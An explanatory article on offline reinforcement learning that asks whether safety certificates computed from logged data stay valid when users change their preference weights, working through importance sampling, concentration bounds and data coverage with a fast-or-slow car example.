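# Do safety guarantees estimated from logged data hold when users change their preferences?

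## What is certified, and what a change of preferences alters

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns to make decisions from a record of past decisions, without trying anything out while it learns. Engineers use it where experiments would be too expensive or could hurt someone. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the example of ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, which is too crowded for trial and error.

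Such a record also lets an analyst check a new system before it goes live. From the record alone, the analyst can sometimes show that the system will keep some harm (accidents, overdoses, harmful answers) below a limit, with a small stated chance of being wrong. Many of these systems let users set how much they care about competing goals, such as speed and comfort, and change their minds later. The guarantee, which rests on data gathered before the user changed the settings, applies to one way of behaving. It remains true of that behaviour when preferences change, but if the new preferences make the system behave differently, it does not cover the new behaviour.

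### The decision problem and the record

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward (a number earned at each step), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

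A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The discounted return of a trajectory adds up its rewards and shrinks the later ones:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward received 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy's choices.

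Logged data is a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and costs that nobody can add to before deployment. The logging policy is the rule that chose the recorded actions. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) calls it the baseline policy, and *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls it the behaviour policy. The target policy is the new rule whose cost we want to bound before using it.

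Satija and colleagues used the intensive-care records of 20,954 patients to learn sepsis treatments under several weightings of survival against adherence to common practice. Thomas and colleagues applied a method to digital marketing data from a Fortune 20 company that lets the user set the lowest acceptable performance and the tolerated risk of falling below it.

### Preferences, and a cost that stands outside them

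A single reward number fits few real decisions well. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants to store water for irrigation and avoid floods. A fuller reservoir helps with irrigation but makes floods harder to avoid. In the multi-objective version of the decision process, each step therefore yields a vector of rewards with one entry per objective. The value vector V(π) of a policy π holds its expected return on each objective.

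Preference weights w, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, turn that vector back into a single number. A policy's score for a given user is the weighted sum w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …, with one term per objective. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng et al., 2025) describes a robot whose users care about speed and energy. A user who puts most of the weight on speed gets fast movement, however much energy that takes, and one who wants to save energy gets a slower robot.

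Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not fix the weights permanently, because the trade-off is not the engineer's to make and people change their minds. Users also often state their preferences only after data collection has ended, which is the setting of *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026). *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) treats users' preferences as if an adversary chose them.

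Some quantities should be kept out of the weighted sum. If accidents were one more weighted objective, enough speed could offset any number of them. A constrained decision process treats accidents as a separate cost, and the algorithm maximises the return among policies whose expected cost stays at or under a limit. Roijers and colleagues call the difference between constraints and objectives fundamental, because any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however high its return. Linear weights cannot enforce this strict priority, as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) also notes.

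### A car that can drive slow or fast

In a simple example, a driving service makes one decision per trip, whether to drive slow or fast. Each trip is a single step, so discounting has no effect. The cost is the rate of incidents per trip, with a limit of 0.10.

| Choice | Incident rate | Comfort | Speed | Trips in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Fast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 200 |

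The incident rates depend on the cars and the roads. The operator cannot see these rates and has to estimate them from the 10,000 logged trips, of which 2% were fast. On average, such a log contains about 196 incidents on slow trips and 60 on fast ones.

Consider a policy that drives fast with probability p. Its expected cost is

0.02(1 − p) + 0.30p = 0.02 + 0.28p.

Setting this equal to 0.10 gives p = 0.08/0.28, so the service may drive fast on up to about 28.6% of trips. The logging policy, with p = 0.02, gives 0.0256, far below the limit.

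Now let a user put weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort. The same policy scores

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)p.

The formula for the score does not include the incident rates. A policy's expected cost depends on the policy and the environment, and its formula does not include the weight w, so users' preferences affect the cost only if they change how the car drives.

### What a certificate is a statement about

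A certificate is a statement, computed from logged data, that a policy keeps its cost under the limit, and it is wrong with probability at most δ. Typically an analyst gets one by computing a confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost, and comparing it with the limit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, write the requirement as

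Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the logged data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a positive value means there is too much of it. For the car, g is the expected incident rate minus 0.10.

δ bounds the probability, over random draws of the log D rather than over trips, that the procedure returns a policy over the limit. If many operators each gathered their own log and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would end up with such a policy. Wang explains for a related guarantee that the probability is over the training data and the algorithm's own randomness, while randomness in deployment is already averaged into the policy's value. A car with a sound certificate will still have incidents, 76 per thousand trips at p = 0.2.

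Satija and colleagues instead give a Bayesian version in which the log is fixed and the environment is uncertain, so δ measures the doubt that remains after seeing the data. Thomas and colleagues (2015) similarly remark that calling a policy safe expresses a belief based on the data, not a property of the policy. Under either interpretation of δ, w plays no role once the policy and the measure of cost are fixed.

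Some algorithms return No Solution Found when they cannot certify any policy. δ then limits how often they issue a false certificate, counted over all logs, including those where they decline. An algorithm that declines on 99 logs out of 100 and errs on the other one meets δ = 0.05, although every certificate it issues is false. Haroon and Fleming (2026) acknowledge in *Certified Safety Curation* that when their method rarely issues certificates, the chance of a violation given a certificate can exceed δ.

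It also matters what a certificate covers. Haroon and Fleming select whole recorded trajectories for training and use 200 labelled ones to certify the selection. In their main experiments they certify, with δ = 0.1, that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories went over the cost budget. They then train a policy to imitate the selected trajectories, and they measure its cost but do not bound it. Such a certificate still holds under new preference weights as long as the selection stays the same, but it does not limit the cost of any policy.

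### Four ways in which a user's wishes can change

**The weights only re-score a fixed policy.** Suppose the car with p = 0.2, whose expected cost is 0.076, has a valid certificate. It scores 0.74 for a user with w = 0.1 and 0.26 for a user with w = 0.9. The second user is much less happy, but the incident rate is the same. More generally, as *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) sets out, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a policy's value under any weights w is the inner product of w with a vector that depends on the policy but not on w. An analyst can therefore estimate that vector once and re-score the policy for every user without affecting the certificate.

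**The weights select another policy.** Most systems with adjustable preferences are designed so that behaviour follows the weights. If the service simply maximises the score, the sign of 2w − 1 determines the best policy, which is always slow below w = 0.5 and always fast above it. A user who moves w from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected cost from 0.02 to 0.30, three times the limit. The certificate is still true of slow driving, but it no longer applies to the car's behaviour because the car now drives fast.

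A change of weights does not always change the policy. In the example, moving from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves it the same. When the policy does change, a new policy without a certificate is not necessarily dangerous. A user who goes from 0.6 back to 0.4 makes the car safer, even though the new policy has no certificate if nobody certified slow driving. But the operator then lacks evidence that the new policy is safe, and getting that evidence can be hard when the log covers the new behaviour poorly, as it does here for fast driving, with 200 trips.

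A preference-conditioned policy is a single trained model that takes the user's preference weights, w, as an input, so changing w does not change the model. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* describes agents of this type that can adapt to new weights in the middle of an episode without retraining. For certification, however, the model counts as a family of policies, one for each setting of w, and a certificate for w = 0.4 covers only the policy at that setting.

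**The weights enter the constraint itself.** Changing the weights then changes the certified quantity, so even a policy that behaves exactly as before can lose its guarantee. In the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues describe in their 2017 paper, the user chooses the measure of harm. Their simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes used the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar. If a clinic later decided to count high blood sugar as well, with weights on the two, the old certificate would still bound the old measure but not the new one. The analyst would have to run the test again on the same policy. Satija and colleagues advise against putting user weights into the safety constraint at all, because a large gain on one objective can then hide a loss on another.

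**The user changes the cost limit.** The policy and its cost can stay the same. A higher limit is harmless, because a cost under 0.10 is also under 0.15. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduces the highest safe share of fast trips from 28.6% to about 10.7%, so the car with p = 0.2 is no longer safe. An operator who kept the confidence bound as well as the verdict can check some new limits without new work. If the bound for a fixed policy was 0.09, the policy passes at every limit from 0.09 upwards with the same δ.

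In practice, a new limit usually requires a new policy. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that most offline methods train for a single limit chosen in advance, while deployments have different requirements. They build one model that takes the desired limit as an input. Changing that input changes both the limit and the car's behaviour, so a bound computed at the old setting no longer applies.

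### When the world changes instead

The environment stays the same in all four cases. Hayes and colleagues state explicitly that when preferences change, the decision process itself is stationary and only something external to it has changed. A change in the environment, by contrast, can push a car over the limit even when user settings and the policy stay the same. If ice raises the incident rate of fast driving from 0.30 to 0.50, the cost for the car with p = 0.2 rises from 0.076 to 0.116, which exceeds the limit.

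Certificates from logged data assume that users' preferences don't change. Thomas and colleagues (2015) state that past data can support a claim about the future only if the probabilities of the starting conditions, transitions and rewards stay the same. They add that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption stops holding over time.

A change in who uses the system can also change the expected cost, because that cost is an average over starting states and new users bring a different mix of them, such as other roads or other hours of the day. This is the one case where preferences and environment are hard to separate, since people who ask for speed may also travel at night. An operator who finds such a pattern needs a separate cost estimate for night trips, even if the car drives as it did before.

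## Bounding a policy's cost from logged data

Suppose the driving service wants to know the incident rate of a car that drives fast on 25% of its trips. It has only the log of a car that drove fast on 2% of its trips, and it does not want to test the new car on the road. It can count each fast trip in the log as more than one trip and each slow trip as less than one, so that the mix matches what the new car would do. This technique is called importance sampling, and estimating one policy's value from another policy's records is called off-policy evaluation. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a guarantee to the estimate. Given a log, a target policy and an error probability δ, its method computes a number that exceeds the policy's true expected return with probability at most δ.

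### Reweighting the record

Write π₀ for the logging policy and π for the target policy. The importance ratio of a recorded trajectory with T steps is a product over those steps:

ρ = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T).

The reweighted return X = ρR is the trajectory's return R multiplied by ρ, and its average over the log estimates the target policy's value. Averaging ρC estimates the policy's expected cost in the same way. In the one-step car example with p = 0.25, a fast trip has the ratio 0.25/0.02 = 12.5, so an incident on a fast trip counts as 12.5 incidents. A slow trip has the ratio 0.75/0.98, or about 0.77.

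The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many logs. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each transition to the next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Everything else cancels, so ρ equals Pr(τ|π)/Pr(τ|π₀), and the expected value of X under the logging policy is

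Σ Pr(τ|π₀) · [Pr(τ|π)/Pr(τ|π₀)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|π) · R(τ),

which is the target policy's value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the same argument. Thanks to the cancellation, the analyst needs no model of the roads or the traffic.

The analyst needs the probability with which the logging policy chose each recorded action. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out that the rest of the policy isn't needed. If the log lacks these probabilities, the analyst can estimate them from the logged data, but then the result is biased in any finite log. The logging policy must also have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, because the sum runs only over trajectories that the logging policy could have produced and omits the contribution of any others.

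### Why a few records dominate

In the one-step example the largest ratio is 12.5, which is manageable. Longer problems are much harder. Suppose a trip has 20 stretches of road, with a separate choice of speed on each, and the logging policy drives fast on 2% of stretches while the target policy drives fast on 25%. Two thirds of the logged trips have no fast stretch. Their ratio is (0.75/0.98)²⁰, about 0.005, so they get almost no weight.

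The new policy would drive five or more fast stretches on 59% of its trips. The logging policy makes such trips about four times in 100,000, and each has a ratio of at least 5,500. About two-thirds of the time, a log of 10,000 trips contains none of them, so the estimate leaves out more than half of what the new policy would do. One warning sign in that case is an average ratio of around 0.4, when it should be close to 1. If one or two such trips do appear, they dominate the estimate. The effective sample size is then small, meaning that the log is only as informative as a much smaller number of records.

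Most reweighted returns are therefore close to zero, and a few are very large. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) describes the general pattern, known as the curse of horizon, in which the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### From an average to a bound

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the reweighted returns, X̄ their average, μ the true value of the target policy, and b the largest value that any X could take. A concentration inequality limits how far X̄ is likely to stray from μ. The simplest one is Hoeffding's, which uses nothing but the range. With probability at least 1 − δ,

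μ ≥ X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance V:

μ ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here b is divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as the logged dataset grows. Both inequalities also work as upper bounds, with plus signs in place of the minus signs.

Anderson's inequality does without b. Sort the sample so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ and set z₀ = 0. Then

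μ ≥ zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min{1, i/n + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)}, with i running from 0 to n − 1.

The bound is the sample mean recomputed with the largest values, a fraction √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the sample, set to zero. The inequality requires all trajectories to come from the same distribution, which in practice means a single logging policy.

Thomas and colleagues wanted the tightness of Bernstein without the dependence on b. Their starting point is that cutting off the upper tail of a distribution can only lower its mean, so a lower bound on the mean after the cut is also a lower bound on the mean before it. They replace each Xᵢ by Yᵢ = min{Xᵢ, c} for some threshold c and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the Yᵢ, whose range is c:

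μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

A high threshold c makes the last term large for the same reason as before, while a low one removes so much of the mean that the bound is loose again. The best value lies in between and depends on the data, but the proof holds only if c is fixed independently of the sample used in the formula. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a random twentieth of the trajectories. For each candidate c, they use the mean and variance of this subset to predict the bound that the remaining trajectories would give. They choose the c with the highest prediction and compute the real bound on the remaining trajectories.

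In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) instead sets aside a fifth of the data, and he compares the method with an earlier one by Bottou and colleagues. They set the threshold at the fifth-largest ratio in the same data they use for the bound, so their guarantee is only approximate.

### The mountain-car test

Thomas and colleagues tested the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain momentum for the other. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a somewhat different one. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, so any lower bound under 0 is uninformative. The average reweighted return was 0.191.

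| Inequality | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The two absurd numbers come from b, the largest possible reweighted return. A ratio of 2.9 at each of 20 steps multiplies to about 1.8 billion, and b was over a billion in this problem. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds use this value even though the largest reweighted return observed was about 316. Dividing by n instead of √n makes the loss 45 times smaller, which does not help when the loss starts in the millions. The best threshold for the truncated bound was around 100, and with that range the bound's last term is only about 0.009.

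Anderson's result also roughly indicates how long the tail is. At n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the inequality sets the largest 0.43% of the sampled values to zero, which is about 430 trajectories, and the average falls from 0.191 to 0.055. Those trajectories therefore contributed about 70% of the estimate.

In a second test, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator they had trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The logging policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million trajectories, the truncated bound was high enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the new policy was better. Collecting that many was feasible for the company, whose site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but would not be for a hospital.

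### What the t-test and the bootstrap gain

These bounds are conservative because they hold for any distribution within the stated range. In Thomas's experiments, the exact methods had error rates near zero where δ allowed 5%. Student's t-test and the bootstrap come closer to the allowed rate by assuming more. The t-test treats the average X̄ as normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples. The bootstrap draws new samples from the log (2,000 in Thomas's version) and assumes that their averages vary as averages over fresh logs would.

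In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions "semi-safe". They tested the truncated bound, the t-test and the bootstrap on samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a skewed distribution that resembles reweighted returns. The truncated bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test was too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached the allowed 5% on large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. They add that medical researchers routinely rely on this kind of bootstrap.

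That reassurance applies only to lower bounds. For an upper bound on a cost, the skew makes the t-test too optimistic. Suppose a log has only 100 car trips and the target policy, with p = 0.25, has a true cost of 0.09. About 55% of such logs contain no incident on a fast trip, which makes both the average and the sample variance small. If such a log has two incidents on slow trips, for example, the t-test gives an upper bound of 0.033, which is below the true cost. The t-test is therefore wrong more than half the time, despite its nominal error rate of 5%. Hoeffding's bound on the same log is above 1.5, which is correct but useless, because the rate cannot exceed 1.

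### What the car's log can certify

The comparison is fairer with 10,000 trips. The table gives upper bounds on the incident rate at δ = 0.05, assuming the incident rates in the log equal the true ones. The limit is 0.10.

| Share of fast trips (p) | True cost | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
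| 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.243 | 0.127 | 0.106 |

For example, when p = 0.10, the largest ratio is 0.10/0.02 = 5, and √(ln 20 / 20,000) is about 0.0122. Hoeffding's margin is the product of these, about 0.061. Adding it to the cost of 0.048 gives a bound of about 0.109.

A car that drives fast on a quarter of its trips (p = 0.25) is safe, but the service cannot show this from this log with any of the three methods. It can certify policies up to about p = 0.09 with the Hoeffding bound and about p = 0.186 with the empirical Bernstein bound, although all policies up to p = 0.286 are safe. Lowering the bound at p = 0.25 to 0.10 would require a log of about 90,000 trips with empirical Bernstein and 2.3 million with Hoeffding.

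Thomas and colleagues also show how to use a bound in reverse, starting from a required value and computing the confidence that the data support. For p = 0.25 and a limit of 0.10, the empirical Bernstein bound gives no confidence, and the t-test gives about 85%.

The margin widens as a user's choice moves the policy further from the logging policy. It grows almost in proportion to p because the ratio of a fast trip does. Mixing the target policy with the logging policy would shrink the margin. Each figure also applies to a single test of a single policy, and every further test on the same log has its own chance of error.

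### Rewards and costs err in opposite directions

Thomas and colleagues designed their method for returns, where the danger is overestimating, so it gives a lower bound. A cost needs an upper bound. The obvious way to get one is to reweight the cost, average it and add the margin instead of subtracting it. The figures in the table come from this calculation. They are valid bounds because the logging policy sometimes chose each action and the analyst knows the largest ratio.

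Suppose instead that the logging policy never drove fast. All 10,000 trips are slow, and a user wants p = 0.9. The target policy drives slow with probability 0.1 and the logging policy did so with probability 1, so every trip has the ratio 0.1. The average reweighted cost is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Since the largest ratio in the log is 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is only 0.0012, and the analyst certifies an incident rate under 0.004. The true rate is 0.272, and collecting more slow trips would narrow the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

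The missing 0.27 is 0.9 × 0.30, the contribution of the fast trips, which the estimate counts as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that, for one-step decisions in general, the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward on the actions that the logging policy never takes. This shortfall is harmless when the quantity is a reward, because a lower bound computed from an estimate that is too low is still a lower bound. Thomas and colleagues prove in their appendix that their guarantee survives missing actions for this reason. But if the quantity is a cost, the same shortfall makes a dangerous policy appear to have almost no cost.

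The remedy is to scale the cost C to lie between 0 and 1, reweight 1 − C as a reward, bound its expected value from below, and subtract that bound from 1. In the example, the average of ρ(1 − C) is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 and its lower bound is 0.097, so the upper bound on the cost is 0.903. This bound is true but gives almost no information about the car, and no one will deploy the car because of it. The fast trips still contribute zero to the average, but the average now measures the absence of incidents, so the bound treats every fast trip as if it had one.

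Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this the mirroring trick and credit it to Thomas and colleagues. Thomas recommends it for a different reason, which is that his truncated bound works well on quantities with a long upper tail. Flipping the returns after reweighting them turns that into a long lower tail, so he advises flipping them first.

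Truncation can also make the estimated cost too low or too high, depending on which quantity is truncated. In the log with 2% fast trips and the policy with p = 0.25, cutting the reweighted cost at c = 2 makes an incident on a fast trip count as 2 instead of 12.5, and the average drops from 0.09 to 0.027. Hoeffding's margin for a range of 2 is 0.024, so the upper bound is about 0.051, well below the true cost. If the analyst cuts ρ(1 − C) at 2 instead, the estimated cost rises to 0.237 before any margin is added. That is far too high, but it is safe because it doesn't understate the true cost.

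Where coverage is adequate, the safe direction loosens the bound only slightly. On the original log, mirroring leaves the Hoeffding bounds unchanged and raises the empirical Bernstein bound from 0.063 to 0.066 at p = 0.10, and from 0.127 to 0.138 at p = 0.25. That seems worth accepting for a bound that still holds when actions are missing.

The largest ratio should be taken over everything the target policy might do. With only two actions, a careful analyst would see that this means dividing 0.9 by zero and would notice the problem. With millions of states, nobody can check every combination, and an analyst who takes the largest ratio from the log will get a small and reassuring number. Some analysts will avoid the mistake by luck, because they record an incident as a negative reward and rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, as Thomas and colleagues do, and so are already working with 1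 − C.

### Betting bounds

Most of the recent progress on the inequalities themselves comes from an idea about gambling. To test a candidate value m for the mean of a nonnegative quantity X, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each record, bets a fraction f of it on X exceeding m. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 − f + fX/m. If m is the true mean, this factor is 1 on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the analyst can therefore rule out every m for which the wealth ever exceeds 20, and the smallest remaining m is the lower bound.

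This argument doesn't use a maximum ratio. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a clinical example of why that matters. Most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the ratios for treated patients are 5, yet a bound that depends on the maximum ratio has to use 1,000.

In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) hedge over all values of f, so the analyst has nothing to tune. They prove that the gap between the bound and the true mean shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of X. They remark that an upper bound on an unbounded nonnegative quantity is much harder to get, and they obtain their upper bound by reweighting 1 minus the reward, which is mirroring again.

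One simulation used a tail so heavy that the sample variance never stabilized. The empirical Bernstein bound jumped whenever an extreme record arrived, while the betting bound stayed steady. On three ordinary data sets, with 48 candidate policies, choosing the policy with the best betting bound was the best method or statistically tied with the best in all nine comparisons. But empirical Bernstein was often close, and a few times slightly ahead.

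Results for the car example are also mixed. For p = 0.25, mirrored betting gives an upper bound of about 0.122 if the most favourable f is fixed in advance, compared with 0.138 for mirrored empirical Bernstein. But an analyst does not know that f in advance, and the hedged version that Ryu and colleagues used in their experiments gives about 0.14, so hedging removes the whole gain here. The large improvements occur where ratios are extreme.

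Other recent papers also use betting bounds. *STaR-Bets* (2025) develops a betting scheme for small samples, where empirical Bernstein bounds tend to be loose because they trade tightness for a simple formula. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which is about testing causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, points out that the maximum ratio does not multiply the width of the interval under betting, as it does under Hoeffding. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) replaces empirical Bernstein with a betting bound on reweighted data, because the betting bound is often tighter when the data are skewed. It does this only for its one-sided guarantee, and still uses empirical Bernstein for two other guarantees that need a margin on both sides.

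### Estimators with less variance

A better inequality gives a tighter bound from the same reweighted values. Another way to tighten the bound is to average values that vary less, but each method of doing so introduces an assumption or a bias.

The self-normalised estimator divides the sum of the reweighted costs by the sum of the ratios instead of by n. Its estimates vary much less, and in Thomas's tests the bootstrap combined with an estimator of this type gave the tightest bounds. But it is biased towards the logging policy. With a single trajectory, the ratio cancels and the estimate is the logged cost. In the example without fast trips, every ratio is 0.1, so the ratios cancel and the policy with p = 0.9 gets an estimated cost of 0.02, the same as slow driving.

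Thomas found the effect in his experiments. When the target policy was worse than the logging policy and the log was small, the bounds were too optimistic far more often than δ allowed. He calls this concerning but "not damning", since a bound that reflects the logging policy's performance will not lead anyone to conclude that the target policy is better. That defence works for comparisons between the two policies but not for a fixed cost limit, because the estimate for a target policy over the limit can reflect the cost of a logging policy under it. Ryu and colleagues list the original self-normalised estimator among the methods without a finite-sample guarantee, though later work has derived bounds for it.

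Marginalised estimators deal with the curse of horizon by using one ratio per state instead of multiplying ratios along a trajectory. The ratio is how often the target policy visits that state divided by how often the logging policy does. This removes the product and the exponential growth it causes. But the target policy has never run, so the analyst has to estimate how often it would visit each state, and a confidence interval must account for errors in those estimates too.

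According to Wang and colleagues, earlier intervals assume either that the recorded transitions are independent draws or that the influence of the starting state fades quickly. Real logs often consist of a few long, dependent trajectories and meet neither assumption. The width of a kernel-based interval by Feng and colleagues also shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, rather than the 4 times needed at the usual square-root rate. Wang and colleagues drop the independence assumption and take the worst case over all environments close to the observed one. They still require the logging policy to visit every state and take every action with positive probability.

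A different approach is to bring in a model. The analyst can train one to predict the cost of each action and use its predictions directly, which gives low variance and, as *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes, possible bias. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to compute confidence intervals when the analyst adds synthetic data to the real log. Doubly robust estimators use a model but correct it with the log. For a one-step decision in state s they average

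ĉ(s, π) + ρ · (C − ĉ(s, a)),

where ĉ(s, a) is the predicted cost of the recorded action and ĉ(s, π) is the predicted cost averaged over what the target policy would do. The ratio now multiplies only the prediction error.

If the analyst knows the true ratios, this estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive betting bounds that stay valid with any model fitted to earlier records. The betting argument requires them to cap the model's predictions, and a looser cap gives tighter bounds on large logs but wider ones on small logs. The log can't correct the model's predictions for actions that the logging policy never takes. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* shows that the resulting bias equals the model's error on those actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. For example, a model that learned from slow trips that driving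 is safe will predict that fast trips are safe too.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the lowest variance that an estimator can reach in large samples of one-step decisions. This minimum is the sum of the variation in expected cost between states and the randomness that remains once state and action are known, multiplied by the squared ratio. The car example has only one state, so the first part is zero. For p = 0.25, the second is 0.67 per trip, compared with 0.94 for plain reweighting. Even with a perfect model and the t-test's assumption of normality, the 95% upper bound is 0.103, still just over the limit, because the 200 fast trips in the log are too few to estimate the incident rate of fast driving precisely enough.

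## How new preference weights move the policy away from the data

The example log has only 200 fast trips because the policy that produced it suited people who prefer slow driving. Real logs, too, often contain many examples of the behaviour that the old preferences favoured and few of anything else. When the weights change, a different policy scores best, and it reaches different states and takes different actions. The log may have few records of these, in which case an analyst can conclude little about the new policy's cost.

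### Why the best policy jumps

The car's best policy switches from always driving slowly to always driving fast when the preference weight w passes 0.5. The switch is abrupt because a policy's score is a straight line in p, the probability of driving fast, so the highest score is at p = 0 or p = 1 unless the line is flat. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore reverses the car's behaviour. At w = 0.51, driving fast scores 0.51 and driving slowly scores 0.49, so the switch gains 0.02 points, but it causes fifteen times as many incidents.

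The same is true of problems with more steps. Let d^π(s, a) be the frequency with which policy π is in state s and takes action a, with later steps discounted as in the return. The policy's score is proportional to the sum, over all states and actions, of each frequency times its weighted reward, so the score is linear in the frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the frequencies that some policy can produce form a shape with flat sides and corners, and a linear function on that shape reaches its maximum at a corner. As w changes, the same corner stays best for a while, and then a different corner becomes best.

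*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a minimal example where the reward is c times the agent's position. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when it is negative, so the best direction changes only when c changes sign. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the best action, and that the policy can still change abruptly even if it chooses at random between tied actions.

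A cost limit shrinks the jump. With the limit of 0.10, the best policy goes from no fast trips to 28.6% of them at w = 0.5. Another option is to reward the policy for being unpredictable, with an entropy bonus of strength τ, which turns the jump into a slope:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, the share of fast trips rises gradually from 12% at w = 0.4 to 88% at w = 0.6. But without a cost limit, the car's cost exceeds 0.10 at about w = 0.45, a lower weight than when the behaviour jumped.

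### One changed decision, many changed states

In a problem with several steps, a single different action can take the car into states that it rarely visited before. Suppose each trip starts with a choice between city streets and a ring road, followed by a choice of speed. The logging policy takes the ring road on 1% of trips and drives fast on 2% of the trips on each road. A log of 10,000 trips then has about 100 ring-road trips, and about two of them are fast. If new weights make a fast trip on the ring road the best choice, the new policy drives fast on the ring road every time, although the log has only about two such trips.

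Neither choice is especially rare in the log, but the combination is. An operator who counts each choice separately, and finds 200 fast trips and 100 ring-road trips, could easily miss this.

### Concentrability

The usual theoretical measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient. Let μ(s, a) be the frequency of a state and action in the distribution that produced the log. For one policy π, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the coefficient as

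C^π = max over all (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

A C^π of 50 means that the policy visits some state and action 50 times as often as the logging policy did. In the one-step car example, C^π is the largest importance ratio. It is 5 for p = 0.10 and 50 for a car that always drives fast. For the fast car on the ring road, it is 1/0.0002 = 5,000.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, make a stricter assumption, that a single number C bounds this ratio for everything any policy could do at any step. The amount of data their guarantees require grows in proportion to C. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, need only a bound, C*, on the ratio for the best policy. When C* = 1, the log came from the best policy.

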